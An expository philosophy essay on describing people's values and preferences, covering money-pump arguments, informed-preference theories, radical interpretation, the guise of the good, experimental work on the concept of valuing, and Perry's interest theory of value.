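Many people prefer lottery 2 to lottery 1, because they don't want to risk getting nothing when they could have $2,400 for certain. But they prefer lottery 3 to lottery 4, because they may well get nothing either way and the larger prize seems worth a little extra risk. The two lotteries in each pair have the same last column, and without that column the first pair would be identical to the second. Independence therefore requires people to choose the lottery with the $2,500 prize in both pairs or in neither. Preferring lottery 2 to lottery 1 requires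 that 34*u*($2,400) > 33*u*($2,500) + *u*($0), and preferring lottery 3 to lottery 4 requires the reverse.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) reports an experiment in which 17 of 29 people had preferences of this kind. Few researchers now think that expected utility theory accurately describes how people choose, but it still has wide support as a theory of how they should choose. In *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics* (1978), Harsanyi argued that its postulates are inescapable criteria of rationality for policy decisions. Allais disagreed, because he thought that when people who otherwise seem rational violate independence, this is evidence that rationality does not require it.

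The same mathematics can be used to describe how people choose or to prescribe how they should choose. Descriptive decision theorists also use utilities and probabilities, but they change the formulas to fit what people do. For example, regret theory, which Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden developed in the 1980s, assumes that people compare what they get with what they would have got from the other option.

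| | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket A | £10 | £20 | £30 |
| Ticket B | £30 | £10 | £20 |
| Ticket C | £20 | £30 | £10 |

Each ticket gives the same chance of each prize, so expected utility theory implies indifference between them. But a person who hates large regrets may mind one chance of being £20 worse off more than she likes two chances of being £10 better off. Ticket A pays £10 more than B on white and on blue but £20 less on red, so she prefers B to A. For the same reason, she prefers C to B and A to C. We can use regret theory to describe these circular preferences precisely without deciding whether she should have them.

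Other models describe gaps in a person's preferences by giving them several utility functions instead of one. Rosa might have one that favours nursing and another that favours teaching. The model ranks one job at least as high as the other only if all her functions do. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves found it "very dubious" that completeness was an appropriate idealisation.

### Circles and gaps as faults

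If someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, a descriptive account records that circular ranking as a fact about them. The usual argument that such a ranking is also irrational is the money pump, in which the person pays for a series of trades that leaves them with the option they started with and less money. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with an example involving three contracts for a university job.

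- Contract A: full professor, $5,000
- Contract B: associate professor, $5,500
- Contract C: assistant professor, $6,000

She prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case she gets more prestige for only slightly less money. But she prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more. She starts with A and pays the dean $20 to exchange it for C, another $20 to exchange C for B, and another $20 to exchange B for A. She now has the contract she started with and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

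One reply is that she could foresee this. Suppose she knows that the dean will make these three offers and no others, and that her preferences are strong enough to outweigh the payments. If she accepted the second offer, she would also accept the third and end up with A, having paid $60. She would rather stop at C, having paid $20, so she will refuse the second offer. Knowing this, she accepts the first offer and pays $20 for a contract that she prefers to her original one, so the dean has not exploited her.

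Gustafsson's answer is to change the order of the offers:

1. The dean offers to let her keep A for $20.
2. If she refuses, he offers to exchange A for B, free of charge.
3. If she refuses again, he offers to exchange A for C, free of charge.

The meeting ends as soon as she accepts an offer, and if she refuses all three she keeps A and her money. She again reasons backwards. At the third offer she would take C, because she prefers it to A. That makes the second offer a choice between B and C, and she would take B. The first offer is then a choice between B and paying $20 for A, and she pays. This time foresight leads her to pay for A, which she could have kept for free.

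An earlier money pump worked against people with foresight, but it assumed that they would trust themselves to choose rationally even after choosing irrationally. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) avoids this assumption with a set-up in which each choice that follows from backward reasoning ends the process.

Another reply is that she could resolve to refuse every offer. Gustafsson answers that if she still prefers C when the dean offers it, refusing it goes against her own preference, which he considers irrational. If her resolution has made her prefer A to C, she escapes only because her preferences no longer form a circle. If it has made her unable to accept, the example left out an option she had at the start, which was to bind herself to refuse.

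The first part of this answer is the easiest to doubt, since people often keep resolutions they would rather break. Gustafsson would say that if she cares about keeping her resolution, we should include that in the description of the outcomes. But then she could also say that she minds paying for A *when she could have kept it for free*. If she minds this enough to prefer B, she will refuse the first offer and accept the second.

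Gustafsson rules this out with the explicitly normative principle that two outcomes count as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. He argues that rational people would not care whether they could have kept A for free. A descriptive account would instead treat the outcomes as different for her if she does care, and so predict that she will not pay.

The money pump argument may show that her preferences are irrational, but it depends on her having them, because they explain why she pays.

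Some philosophers deny that circular preferences are always irrational. Larry Temkin's view suggests an example in which someone compares a first car with a second by speed, the second with a third by safety, and the third with the first by beauty. They could then prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. John Broome replies that how desirable a car is should not depend on what we compare it with, and that "better than" is transitive by definition. If he is right, judgments of betterness that form a circle cannot all be correct. But someone can value things without judging them good, so their values could still form a circle.

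Gaps are less clearly faults. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers think that people can be rational without having a view about every pair of options. Most decision theorists require only that people could fill their gaps without breaking any other rational requirement, such as transitivity. Rosa's gap between nursing and teaching could easily meet this requirement.

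Gustafsson argues that gaps in preferences are irrational too. Rosa has no preference between teaching and nursing, even if nursing pays slightly more. If she had the better-paid nursing job, she could exchange it for teaching, and then teaching for the worse-paid nursing job. She would never choose an option she ranked below the alternative, but she would end up with less pay for the same work.

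However, nothing in Rosa's preferences makes her accept both exchanges. She might become a teacher and stay one. Gustafsson therefore needs further principles to show that the gap itself is irrational. On a descriptive account, the gap is just a place where we cannot predict Rosa's choice from her ranking.

### Correcting preferences before counting them

Money-pump arguments are objections to the structure of a person's preferences. Theories of welfare, which are about what is good for people or what a society should promote, may also give grounds for objecting to the content of those preferences.

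In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia. Drug A is the best treatment, but Ron mistakenly thinks drug B is, so he actually prefers B and asks for it. His "informed" preference is for A, because he would prefer A if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it. Harsanyi thinks ethics and welfare economics should use informed preferences. He also excludes preferences he considers spurious, such as a compulsion to keep washing one's hands, or a fashionable taste that someone has talked himself into.

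Well-informed people can still have cruel preferences. In other work, Harsanyi argued that a utilitarian should exclude antisocial preferences, such as those based on sadism, envy or malice, when adding up everyone's utility. He took utilitarianism to rest on goodwill towards everyone, which cannot oblige us to help one person hurt another. Ng discusses this proposal and would go further. He thinks that when concern for others makes people's preferences diverge from their own welfare, social evaluation should ignore that concern, whether it is kind or malicious.

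In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly thinks about the relevant facts. In his article *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton proposed that what is good for a person depends on what a fully informed version of them, reasoning without mistakes, would want them to want.

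Railton's version is better suited to people who know they are ignorant. If Ron knew everything about pneumonia, he would not need a second opinion. But his informed self, thinking about Ron's actual situation, might want him to get one.

Now compare Ron with Viktor, a sadist who enjoys frightening people and knows exactly how much they suffer.

| Approach | Viktor's desire to frighten people | Ron's preference for drug B |
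|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi's corrections | Exclude it as antisocial | Replace it with a preference for A |
| Brandt's test | Keep it if it survives full information | Reject it, since the facts would remove it |
| Railton's test | Count it only if Viktor's informed self would want him to have it | Favour A, which Ron's informed self would want him to take |
| Descriptive account | Record it as a held value | Record it and explain it by his false belief |

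Information would reliably correct Ron's mistake, but Viktor's cruel desire might not weaken even if he understood how he came to have it. His informed self might want him to lose the desire only because it will land him in prison. Railton's test concerns what is good for Viktor, so a desire can pass it even if it is bad for everyone else.

A descriptive account records that Viktor values other people's fear, because otherwise it could not explain why he goes to such trouble to cause it. Economists study milder cases. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes research on games that show people are willing to make others worse off even at a cost to themselves. A theory that excluded spite from the start would have trouble explaining this behavior.

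In Ron's case, a descriptive account can distinguish what he values from what he believes. He values recovering, and prefers B only because he thinks it will help him recover. The claim that he would choose A if a doctor explained the facts is also descriptive, although it may be hard to test. Harsanyi's theory becomes normative when he adds that this hypothetical preference should count instead of the actual one.

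Harsanyi describes informed preferences as a person's actual preferences, corrected for his factual errors. This description is reasonable for Ron, who wanted to recover all along. But information can also change what people care about. A man who loves sausages might lose his taste for them after a day in a slaughterhouse, but it would be wrong to say he had never really liked them.

### Explanation, prediction and self-criticism

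An account of values can explain and predict what people do without imposing rational requirements on those values. For example, a nurse who wants to predict which drug Ron will ask for needs to know his actual preference, because his informed preference would give the wrong answer. Similarly, regret theory, which allows circular preferences, can explain the choices that Allais described.

Circular preferences make some predictions harder. If the dean offered all three contracts at once, we could not predict that the applicant would take her favourite, because for each contract there is another she prefers. Gustafsson considers a rule that would permit her to choose any of the three, but we could not use it to predict which she *will* choose. We would need to know something about her besides her ranking, such as whether she tends to take the last contract mentioned, which psychologists might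 discover.

Most descriptive theorists have avoided the problem by keeping transitivity. Francesco Guala and Chris Starmer have argued that this reflects a bias towards principles that theorists consider rational, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One defence is that most people will recognise and follow an obviously rational principle. That is a claim about how people behave, so researchers should test it instead of assuming it.

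Even without rational norms, a person can recognise her own circular ranking as a problem. After losing $60, the applicant can see that she is worse off by her own standards, because she prefers having A and the money to having A without it. She may also dislike being inconsistent, or believe that she ought not to have circular preferences. A descriptive account can include her acceptance of this norm without assuming that the norm is correct.

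People do sometimes revise their preferences for such reasons. At a symposium in Paris in 1952, Allais got the statistician Leonard Savage to make choices that violated Savage's own theory. On reflection, Savage decided that these choices were mistakes and changed them. In a 1968 study, Kenneth MacCrimmon found that business executives violated many principles of expected utility theory. After considering arguments on both sides, they tended to correct violations of transitivity but were more likely to stand by choices like those in Allais's example.

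A descriptive account can explain why an executive who dislikes circular preferences would want to get rid of a circle in her own. But the circle does not determine which of her preferences she should change, and she might not want to change any of them. The applicant could say that she will never meet such a dean and is happy with her preferences as they are. Gustafsson would still call them irrational, because he thinks someone's rationality should not depend on whom she happens to meet. A descriptive account covers only the facts that her preferences are circular and that she does not mind, not whether they are irrational.

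## Whether attributing values already assumes norms

Someone giving a descriptive account can record the job applicant's circular preferences without calling them irrational. But they must first decide that those are her preferences, and some philosophers think that deciding this already assumes norms. One argument for this view starts from how people interpret each other, another from what valuing is, and a third from how people use the word "values".

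### Charity in interpretation

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl, down to the charges of his particles, and nothing yet about his mind. Lewis wants to know how the physical facts settle what Karl believes and desires, not how a real investigator could find out. He proposes six principles that a correct interpretation must satisfy. Four of them involve Karl's language. The other two are about how his attitudes relate to his circumstances and behaviour:

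- *Rationalization.* Karl's beliefs and desires must give him good reasons for what he does. Of the things he could do, he should do one that has the highest expected utility by his own lights.
- *Charity.* Karl should come out as believing what he ought to believe and desiring what he ought to desire.

The argument against norm-free accounts of values builds on a line from Donald Davidson, which Lewis quotes. Davidson wanted an interpretation to make a person "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good".

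1. Someone has a held value only if a correct interpretation of them includes it.
2. A correct interpretation must make the person largely rational and, as far as the evidence allows, a lover of the good.
3. "Rational" and "good" are normative words.
4. So whether someone has a held value depends partly on norms.

Premise 2 does not place Karl under a norm. If an interpretation makes him wildly irrational, that counts against the interpretation, not against Karl. For Lewis, the principles partly define belief and desire rather than just guiding interpreters. States count as Karl's beliefs and desires only if they more or less fit the principles. It is then an empirical claim that nearly all human beings have states that fit, though Lewis thinks everybody takes it for granted.

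The best reply to the argument is that we can use a pattern in a definition without recommending it. "Karl does what has the highest expected utility, given his beliefs and desires" describes a pattern in his attitudes and movements. We may also think the pattern is good, but the definition doesn't depend on that judgment. Similarly, we can say that real gases roughly obey the ideal gas law without thinking that they ought to.

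The word "roughly" is needed because Luis acts against his own judgment and many people violate the axioms of expected utility. Lewis allows for this, suggesting that when no interpretation fits all the principles, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief, several compromises may be equally good and there may be no fact about which is right. In his 1983 *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, he admits that he had considered Karl too much in isolation, which would be right only for a unique being. If other people matter to the interpretation, Karl could perhaps be very irrational, as long as states like his usually work better in others.

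Davidson would reject the comparison with gases. In *Mental Events* (1970), he argued that an interpreter keeps adjusting their whole picture of a person in light of an ideal of rationality, and that nothing in physics plays that role. If no formula captures this ideal, an interpreter must judge case by case whether Karl's attitudes make sense together, and that judgment is normative. Even decision theory, which looks like such a formula, can be applied to the dinner guest and his apples only after we decide which options count as different. A theorist may decide this, as Gustafsson does, by asking which differences it is rational to care about.

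A defender of the descriptive account can instead ask which differences the guest does care about. But finding that out takes more interpretation, so Davidson's objection has some force. It may show that nobody can say what a person values without relying on some standard of good reasoning, but it doesn't show that the account assumes moral facts.

In *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, Colin McGinn (1986) argues that attributing beliefs does not require charity. He reasons that if Davidson were right, traditional sceptical worries, such as whether there is an external world, would not arise, yet they do. His argument concerns how far people's beliefs must be true, and does not challenge the requirement that their attitudes make sense of what they do.

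### From rational norms to moral ones

Interpreting Karl as rational is different from interpreting him as good, and the two aims can conflict. Marco, who is unkind to his neighbours, could be a rational enemy or a friend who is hopeless at acting on his values. Charity about desires favours the friend, while Rationalization favours the enemy, the interpretation most people would accept.

Perfect consistency does not seem to make someone good. Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses an imaginary Caligula whose only aim is to make other people suffer and whose attitudes are perfectly consistent. Followers of Kant would say that he must still be making some mistake in his reasoning. Unless they are right, an account that assumes rational norms does not thereby assume moral ones.

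Moral norms could still enter directly, through the clause that Karl should desire what he ought to desire. Lewis explains that this means what he ought to desire *in our opinion*, since we can hardly use an opinion we don't hold. A crude version of charity would give Karl our own desires wherever the other principles allow. Applying it means comparing Karl with us, which we could do even if our moral opinions were false or there were no moral facts.

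Lewis's improved version lets Karl's desires differ from ours. It requires only a common set of basic values that would produce roughly our desires when combined with our beliefs, and roughly Karl's when combined with his. Even this holds only approximately, because training can change basic values. Karl, for example, may or may not have learned to like raw eel. If Marco wrongly believes that the neighbours poisoned his dog, the improved principle lets us attribute to him a desire to keep up the feud, because we might have kept one up too if we had believed the same.

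Charity may also be a reasonable assumption about human beings. Kauppinen (2006), in *Lovers of the Good*, argues that a random person probably knows it is wrong to kick a man who is on the ground. Without other evidence, we do better to assume that people value what is good. He also gives the example of Jonathan, who thinks George W. Bush is doing a great job as president. Kauppinen says that people who find this opinion odd first suppose that Jonathan has his facts wrong, then that he has dubious values, and only as a last resort that he is irrational.

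Charity, treated as a prediction about what people value, can be wrong in particular cases. Kauppinen says that nobody has any difficulty attributing reprehensible values to Hitler, because the evidence is overwhelming. The prediction can also be made without the word "good", since someone who thought all moral claims were false could still predict that a stranger will dislike seeing a man kicked. Armstrong and Mindermann proved only that inferring values from behaviour requires some further assumption, and a prediction of this kind could be that assumption.

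Lewis's version still faces a difficulty because "we" do not all agree. If Karl's desires depend on ours, a kind interpreter and a cruel one might be entitled to different conclusions about him. Comparing Karl with people in general would reduce the problem, though psychologists would first have to interpret those people too.

### Seeing things as good

The guise of the good is an old doctrine that people want things only because those things seem good to them in some way. Applied to valuing, it supports an argument that does not depend on interpretation.

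1. To value something is to see it as good, or to take there to be reasons in its favour.
2. So an account of valuing has to mention goodness or reasons.
3. Goodness and reasons are normative.
4. So no account of valuing is free of norms.

Watson's early account, on which values are what a person judges to be part of a good life, is one version of premise 1. Street gives another when she describes valuing as taking something to be a reason. In *Constructivism about Reasons* (2008), she adds that this attitude has a structure. Suppose Luis says that he has conclusive reason to quit smoking. He is fully aware that he can't quit unless he throws away his cigarettes, but he sees no reason at all to throw them away. According to Street, Luis never took himself to have a reason to quit, rather than taking himself to have one and reasoning badly about it.

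This makes a rational requirement part of what valuing is, much as Lewis makes rationality part of what belief and desire are. Luis still satisfies Street's condition if he sees that he has a reason to throw the cigarettes away but keeps them anyway. Someone fails it only if they are fully aware of the facts and still see no reason at all to take the means.

Michael Stocker attacked the guise of the good in *Desiring the Bad* (1979). One of his examples is a politician who used to care a great deal about suffering in distant parts of the world and now cares only about his family and friends. The politician still believes he could do the same good, but it no longer moves him. Stocker thinks that tiredness, illness and despair often have this effect. He also thinks that people can want to harm those they hate without seeing any good in the harm.

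David Velleman's *The Guise of the Good* (1992) gives examples of people who are drawn to something because it is bad. Satan in *Paradise Lost* resolves that evil will be his good. Velleman suggests that if this meant only that Satan had come to think evil things were good, he would be a rather harmless Satan, pursuing the good but mistaken about where to find it. Someone in deep despair may likewise be drawn to a course of action because it seems worthless. To explain these cases, Velleman proposes that desiring something is regarding it as a thing to be brought about, which is different from regarding it as right or good to bring about.

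The politician shows that a person can judge something good without valuing it, as Ana does with honesty. This is consistent with the claim that everyone who values a thing thinks it good. The desperate man and the hater challenge the guise of the good as a theory of desire, but a defender of the claim about valuing can say that they merely want what they pursue and do not value it, as Watson said of the losing squash player.

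That defence is less convincing for Satan, who has organised his whole existence around his rebellion, or for Marco, who would be sorry to see the feud end even if he admits it is petty. A defender could say that the feud still *seems* good to Marco, as a stick in water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. That may be true, but if the only evidence for it is Marco's attachment to the feud, then saying that the feud seems good to him only restates that he is attached to it.

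Philosophers disagree about premise 1. *Valuing ice cream sandwiches* lists Michael Smith among those who identify valuing with judging good, and Watson, in later work, among those who distinguish the two. It reports that others take valuing to combine a judgment of goodness with motivation and emotions, and it favours this view. A theorist who defines valuing in terms of caring or second-order desires can reject premise 1 outright.

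### Normative content and normative attribution

Someone who accepts premise 1 can still resist the conclusion. A person can report that the villagers of Salem believed in witches without believing in witches themselves. The word "witch" identifies what the villagers' beliefs were about, and facts about the villagers make the report true. In the same way, "Marco sees the feud as good" can be true even if the feud is worthless, and even if nothing at all is good. Marco's state has normative content, since it presents something as good, but attributing that state to him is a psychological claim.

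According to this reply, the step from premise 3 to the conclusion fails. The argument shows that an account of valuing may have to contain a normative word, but not that anyone who uses the account has to endorse what the word expresses.

Social scientists have long relied on this distinction. In 1951, the anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn defined a value as an explicit or implicit conception of the desirable, held by an individual or a group, that influences which means and ends they select. He distinguished the desirable, which people think it proper to want, from what they merely happen to want. Rosa's craving for crisps is therefore not a value unless she also thinks crisps are proper to want. Ana's belief in honesty is not a value either, because it does not influence what she selects.

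Kluckhohn defines a value as a conception of the desirable. "Desirable" is a normative word, but we can say that someone has a conception of the desirable without endorsing it, just as a historian can say that people in Salem believed in witches without believing in them herself. An anthropologist can report that a village regards revenge as desirable, and a colleague who thinks revenge is always wrong can check the report. The two can agree about what the villagers think while disagreeing about revenge.

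Not every theorist can use this reply. Subjectivists explain goodness in terms of what people value, so their explanation becomes circular if valuing something is seeing it as good. Noncognitivists face a similar difficulty. A definition with normative content can therefore avoid assuming moral facts and still not be neutral between theories of morality. Definitions in terms of caring or second-order desire are available to all of these theories.

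Another worry is that attributing values involves attributing concepts. To see the feud as good, Marco must have the concept of goodness, and some philosophers think that having any concept involves being subject to norms for using it correctly. If they are right, even the report about Salem assumes norms, since it implies that the villagers had the concept of a witch, and so does the report that Rosa expects rain. Because the worry applies to every description of what anyone thinks, it gives no special reason to doubt descriptive accounts of values. The norms in question also concern the correct use of words and ideas, and don't imply moral claims such as that someone ought to keep a promise.

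### How people use the word "values"

Lewis, Watson and most other philosophers assume that what someone values depends only on that person's psychology. Knobe and Roedder challenged this assumption with experiments in *The ordinary concept of valuing* (2009). They found that people are more willing to say that someone values a thing when they themselves think it is good.

In one version of their story, a man called Jim lives in a culture where most people believe in racial equality. Jim agrees with them, but he sometimes feels a pull towards racial discrimination and acts on it, and he wishes he could stop feeling it. In the other version, most people in Jim's culture are extremely racist. Jim agrees with them, but he sometimes feels a pull towards equality and acts on it, and he wishes he could stop. The second Jim is loosely based on Huckleberry Finn, who thinks it is wrong to help an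 escaped slave but helps him anyway.

In both versions, Jim has a feeling that opposes his belief and that he would rather not have. If valuing is purely psychological, he values what his feelings pull him towards either in both versions or in neither. But people tended to say that the second Jim valued equality and the first did not value discrimination.

In *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) repeated the experiment with 54 undergraduates. Participants read one version and rated several statements from 1 (strongly agree) to 9 (strongly disagree). One statement was that, despite his conscious beliefs, Jim "actually values" equality or discrimination.

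| What the statement said (average rating, lower means more agreement) | Pull towards equality | Pull towards discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Jim actually values it | 4.41 | 6.63 |
| His true self draws him towards it | 4.07 | 5.63 |
| His feelings draw him towards it | 3.93 | 4.22 |
| His beliefs draw him towards it | 6.33 | 6.59 |

The differences were statistically significant in the first two rows but not in the last two, so participants seem to have understood Jim's beliefs and feelings in the same way in both versions. The average of 4.41 is only slightly on the agreeing side of the midpoint. Participants were therefore modestly inclined to say that the second Jim values equality, and more clearly reluctant to say that the first values discrimination.

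In another of Knobe and Roedder's studies, which Kauppinen describes, participants read about Susan, who had a religious upbringing, became an atheist at college and now sees nothing wrong with sex before marriage. She wants to sleep with her future husband, feels guilty about it, and wishes she didn't feel guilty. Members of a Mormon Bible study group thought abstaining was good and said that Susan valued it. People in a Manhattan park thought abstaining was neither good nor bad and did not attribute the value to her. Since both groups read the same story, its wording can't explain the difference. But the groups may also have had different ideas about what religious guilt is usually like.

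Ordinary writing provides some evidence too. *The Ordinary Concept of Happiness (and Others Like It)*, by Phillips, Misenheimer and Knobe, reports a web search for phrases such as "she values *x*" and "she thinks *x* is good". Two raters judged whether each writer also seemed to regard *x* as good. They thought so in 93% of the passages about valuing, but in only 40% of those about thinking something good, which did not differ significantly from chance. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because writers often use "she thinks" to hint that they disagree.

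From results like these, one could argue:

1. People are more willing to say that someone values a thing if they think the thing is good.
2. The best explanation is that being good is one of the features that make the word "values" apply.
3. A correct definition of valuing must include the features that make the word apply.
4. So no purely descriptive definition of valuing is correct.

Premise 1 is well supported, at least for people in conflict with themselves. Premise 2 fits the larger theory Knobe argues for in *Person as Scientist, Person as Moralist*, that moral considerations are part of the basic abilities people use to make sense of the world and do not just distort those abilities.

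Kauppinen rejects premise 2. He grants that moral opinions affect whom we *describe* as valuing something, but denies that they are part of what would make the description true. He thinks they have this effect because readers know little about these characters and fill in the rest charitably. They may suppose that the man drawn towards equality has begun to doubt what his culture taught him, and that the man drawn towards discrimination has a passing impulse that fits nothing else in his life. Readers then give different answers because they have imagined two different psychologies, although they mean the same purely psychological thing by "values" each time.

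Kauppinen also proposed a test. Researchers could ask people whether the man in the story probably feels bad when he sees a person of any race in serious pain, or has doubts about his moral beliefs. If Kauppinen is right, people who think so should be more likely to say that the man values equality.

The answers about Jim's true self partly support him. In the statistical analysis by Newman and colleagues, these answers accounted for some of the story's effect on judgments about what Jim values, and answers about beliefs and feelings did not. They conclude that people think everyone has a good true self and values whatever that self is drawn towards. This could be an optimistic theory of human psychology, in which case "values" still describes a mental state. Or people might refuse to call any part of a person the "true self" unless they approved of it, in which case saying what someone values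 would involve a moral judgment.

In a later experiment with 570 people, Newman and colleagues first told participants that the character was fundamentally good or fundamentally evil deep down. If judgments about valuing depend on an ordinary belief about the true self, this information should change them. It had an effect across several kinds of judgment, including happiness and blame, but the effect for valuing was only a tenth of a standard deviation. With eight groups of roughly equal size, about 140 people would have answered the question about valuing, and chance could easily produce a difference that small. So the experiment doesn't show which interpretation is right.

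Premise 2 also fits poorly with how we describe villains. If the word "value" applied only to good things, "Hitler valued a world without Jews" would sound false or confused, and it does not. According to Kauppinen, Knobe and Roedder suggested only that goodness is something like a tie-breaker, neither necessary nor sufficient. In that case, goodness matters mainly when we describe people with conflicting attitudes, like Luis, and has little effect when we describe someone wholehearted, like Viktor the sadist.

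### Technical definitions and ordinary judgments

Even if moral opinions are part of the ordinary word's meaning, premise 3 is false of technical definitions. In physics, someone who holds a heavy suitcase still for an hour does no work on it. This differs from the ordinary meaning of "work", but that doesn't make the physics wrong. A definition of held values can also depart from ordinary speech if it is clear and helps to explain what people do. Anyone who defines values this way would have to stop claiming that the definition states what everyone already means.

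The experiments are a bigger problem for the way philosophers test such definitions, which is by asking what we would ordinarily say about particular people. Luis wants to smoke, and the woman whose parents taught her that dancing is sinful wants to dance, but both wish they didn't want to. Most people would say that Luis does not value smoking, but it was hard to believe that the woman does not value dancing. Since smoking is harmful and dancing is not, we may be judging these two the way the participants judged Jim.

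They also differ psychologically, since she has concluded that dancing is not wrong, whereas he thinks smoking is bad for him. This difference disappears if we imagine another woman who still believes dancing is sinful, would gladly lose the desire to dance, and goes every week with the same mixture of longing and regret that Luis feels about cigarettes. Anyone who says that this second woman values dancing but Luis does not value smoking has to find another difference between their minds. If the only difference is that dancing is harmless, a descriptive definition must treat the two alike, even if that means rejecting what most people would say about one of them.

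## From what is valued to what is good

Using a descriptive definition of held values, we can say that Marco values his feud without saying whether the feud is good. Some philosophers go further and use facts like this one to define goodness itself. On the simplest version, to be good is just to be valued by somebody.

### Wanting a thing and being glad of it

Two Austrian philosophers, Christian von Ehrenfels and Alexius Meinong, developed detailed theories of this kind in the 1890s. Ehrenfels thought that things have value because people desire them. He rejected the idea that people desire things because they notice a mysterious quality of value in them. Meinong based value on feeling instead. He thought, roughly, that a thing has value for someone if its existence makes her glad.

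Ehrenfels and Meinong disagreed about things that people already have. Rosa owns her grandmother's piano, so she can't be hoping to get it, yet it clearly has value for her. Ehrenfels therefore had to appeal to what she would desire if she were not sure that the piano still existed. Meinong's theory seems to fit the piano better, but on most days Rosa walks past it and feels nothing. He later counted sorrow at a thing's absence as well as gladness at its existence, which covers how she would feel if the piano were destroyed.

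After these changes, both theories depend on how Rosa would respond in a situation she isn't in, and they would usually imply that the same things have value. Ralph Barton Perry tried to combine them in *The Definition of Value*. He argued that enjoying something includes trying to prolong it, and that wanting something includes looking forward to having it. He still distinguished present values from prospective ones, because people can work for years to get something and then find that it means nothing to them.

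### Any object of any interest

Perry used "interest" for any liking or disliking, including a standing disposition to either. In 1914 he defined value as the fulfilment of an interest. In *General Theory of Value* (1926), he held that any object acquires value when anyone takes any interest in it. Marco's feud is therefore good in so far as he likes it and bad in so far as his neighbours hate it. These verdicts don't contradict each other, just as a town can be north of one city and south of another.

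The word "any" is Perry's answer to an objection from the English philosopher G. E. Moore. If "good" meant "what I like", Marco could call the feud good and his neighbours could call it bad without disagreeing, because each would be talking about their own likings. Perry accepted this objection and let "good" refer to everybody's interests, which gives Marco and the neighbours a common subject. They can then disagree about whether the feud is good on balance, provided there is a way to add interests up.

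Perry's 1926 book gives three measures:

- *Intensity.* Of two things a person likes, the one she likes more strongly is better.
- *Preference.* Of two things a person likes, the one she would choose over the other is better.
- *Inclusiveness.* A thing that satisfies one set of interests is worse than a thing that satisfies all of those interests and some others too.

Only inclusiveness compares the interests of different people. A concert that pleases Rosa and Marco is better than one that pleases only Rosa. But Viktor enjoys frightening people, so he and his victims can't both be satisfied. Neither his interests nor theirs include the other's, so inclusiveness doesn't rank either above the other. Perry's ideal was a world in which people had come to want things they could all have, but that doesn't settle what is better while Viktor still enjoys frightening people. Perry also has to say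 that the victims' fear has some value because Viktor likes it, whereas many people would say that his enjoyment makes the situation worse.

Other philosophers had tried to avoid such results by counting only superior interests, such as those of a whole community or those based on true beliefs. Perry replied that these interests are superior only because they contain more interest. A man who admires some lace because he thinks it is handmade will stop admiring it if he learns that a machine made it. Admiration based on a true belief is more likely to last, and so produces more value, but mistaken admiration produces some value too. If Marco keeps up his feud because he wrongly thinks the neighbours poisoned his dog, the feud has value for as long as he believes it.

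Perry insisted that liking a thing creates its value rather than detecting it. If liking detected value, the value would have to be there already, and nobody could define it as the thing's being liked. Meinong, by contrast, eventually came to think that feelings can reveal values that do not depend on anyone's response.

Perry supported his view by asking readers to attend to where a quality seems to be. However closely they attend to a blue sky, the blue stays in the sky, but when they attend to a tiresome place, the tiresomeness turns out to be their own tiredness. Similarly, the moon itself seems cool to Byrnes, but he thinks his brain has merely learned to respond favourably to thoughts about it. Even if both are right about these examples, a moral realist need not think that people can see the wrongness of cruelty as they see a colour, so failing to find it by looking is weak evidence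 against realism.

### What people would value if they imagined it fully

Lewis defined valuing something as desiring to desire it. On his theory, something is good, or a value, if we would be disposed to value it under the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. To find out whether a quiet life in the country is good, a person would imagine it as fully as she can, including the infrequent buses, and see whether she then wants to want it.

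This gives Lewis an advantage over Perry, because people can be wrong about what is good even when they know what they like. Someone who dreams of country life, for example, may never have imagined an ordinary wet winter day there. But the theory depends on who "we" are. Viktor already imagines his victims' fear fully, and he may want to go on wanting it. Lewis accepted that if people's dispositions differ in this way, what is a value for some is not a value for others, so whether goodness is the same for everyone depends on how alike those dispositions are.

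Byrnes doubts that people are alike enough. He thinks they have the same kinds of innate drive, such as compassion and the desires for revenge and admiration, but in very different strengths. He also doubts that reflection would lead even one person to a single result. Once someone likes a way of thinking, such as trusting her gut, she uses it in her later reflections, so the order in which she considers things could affect her conclusions. If the same is true of vivid imagining, there may be no fact about what Rosa would value after imagining everything fully. Lewis could count as values only the things she would value whatever the order, but there might be few of them.

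Lewis thought that people might also mean something by "good" that his theory doesn't capture, something that nobody could fully imagine without valuing it. If so, error theorists are strictly speaking right that nothing is good, and his definition picks out the nearest thing that exists.

### From "is" to "ought"

In his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739-40), David Hume remarked that writers on morality go from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining how the second follow from the first.

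1. Marco wants the feud to continue.
2. It will continue only if he insults his neighbours at the village fair.
3. So he ought to insult them.

The conclusion needs a further premise, such as "people ought to do whatever sustains the things they want". Perry's definition, by which the feud is good if Marco likes it, does not remove the need for this premise. If "good" means only that somebody likes the feud, calling it good does not imply that anyone ought to continue it. If "good" also implies that someone ought to continue it, Marco's liking the feud is not enough to show that it is good.

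Moore's open question, from his *Principia Ethica* (1903), is a test of definitions themselves. "He is a bachelor, but is he unmarried?" is a question that only someone who didn't know the word "bachelor" would ask. "Marco likes the feud, but is it good?" makes perfect sense. Applied to Perry's definition, the argument runs:

1. If "good" meant "object of an interest", nobody who understood both expressions could seriously wonder whether an object of interest was good.
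2. People do seriously wonder about this.
3. So the two expressions differ in meaning.
4. Expressions that differ in meaning stand for different properties.
5. So being good is not the same as being an object of an interest.

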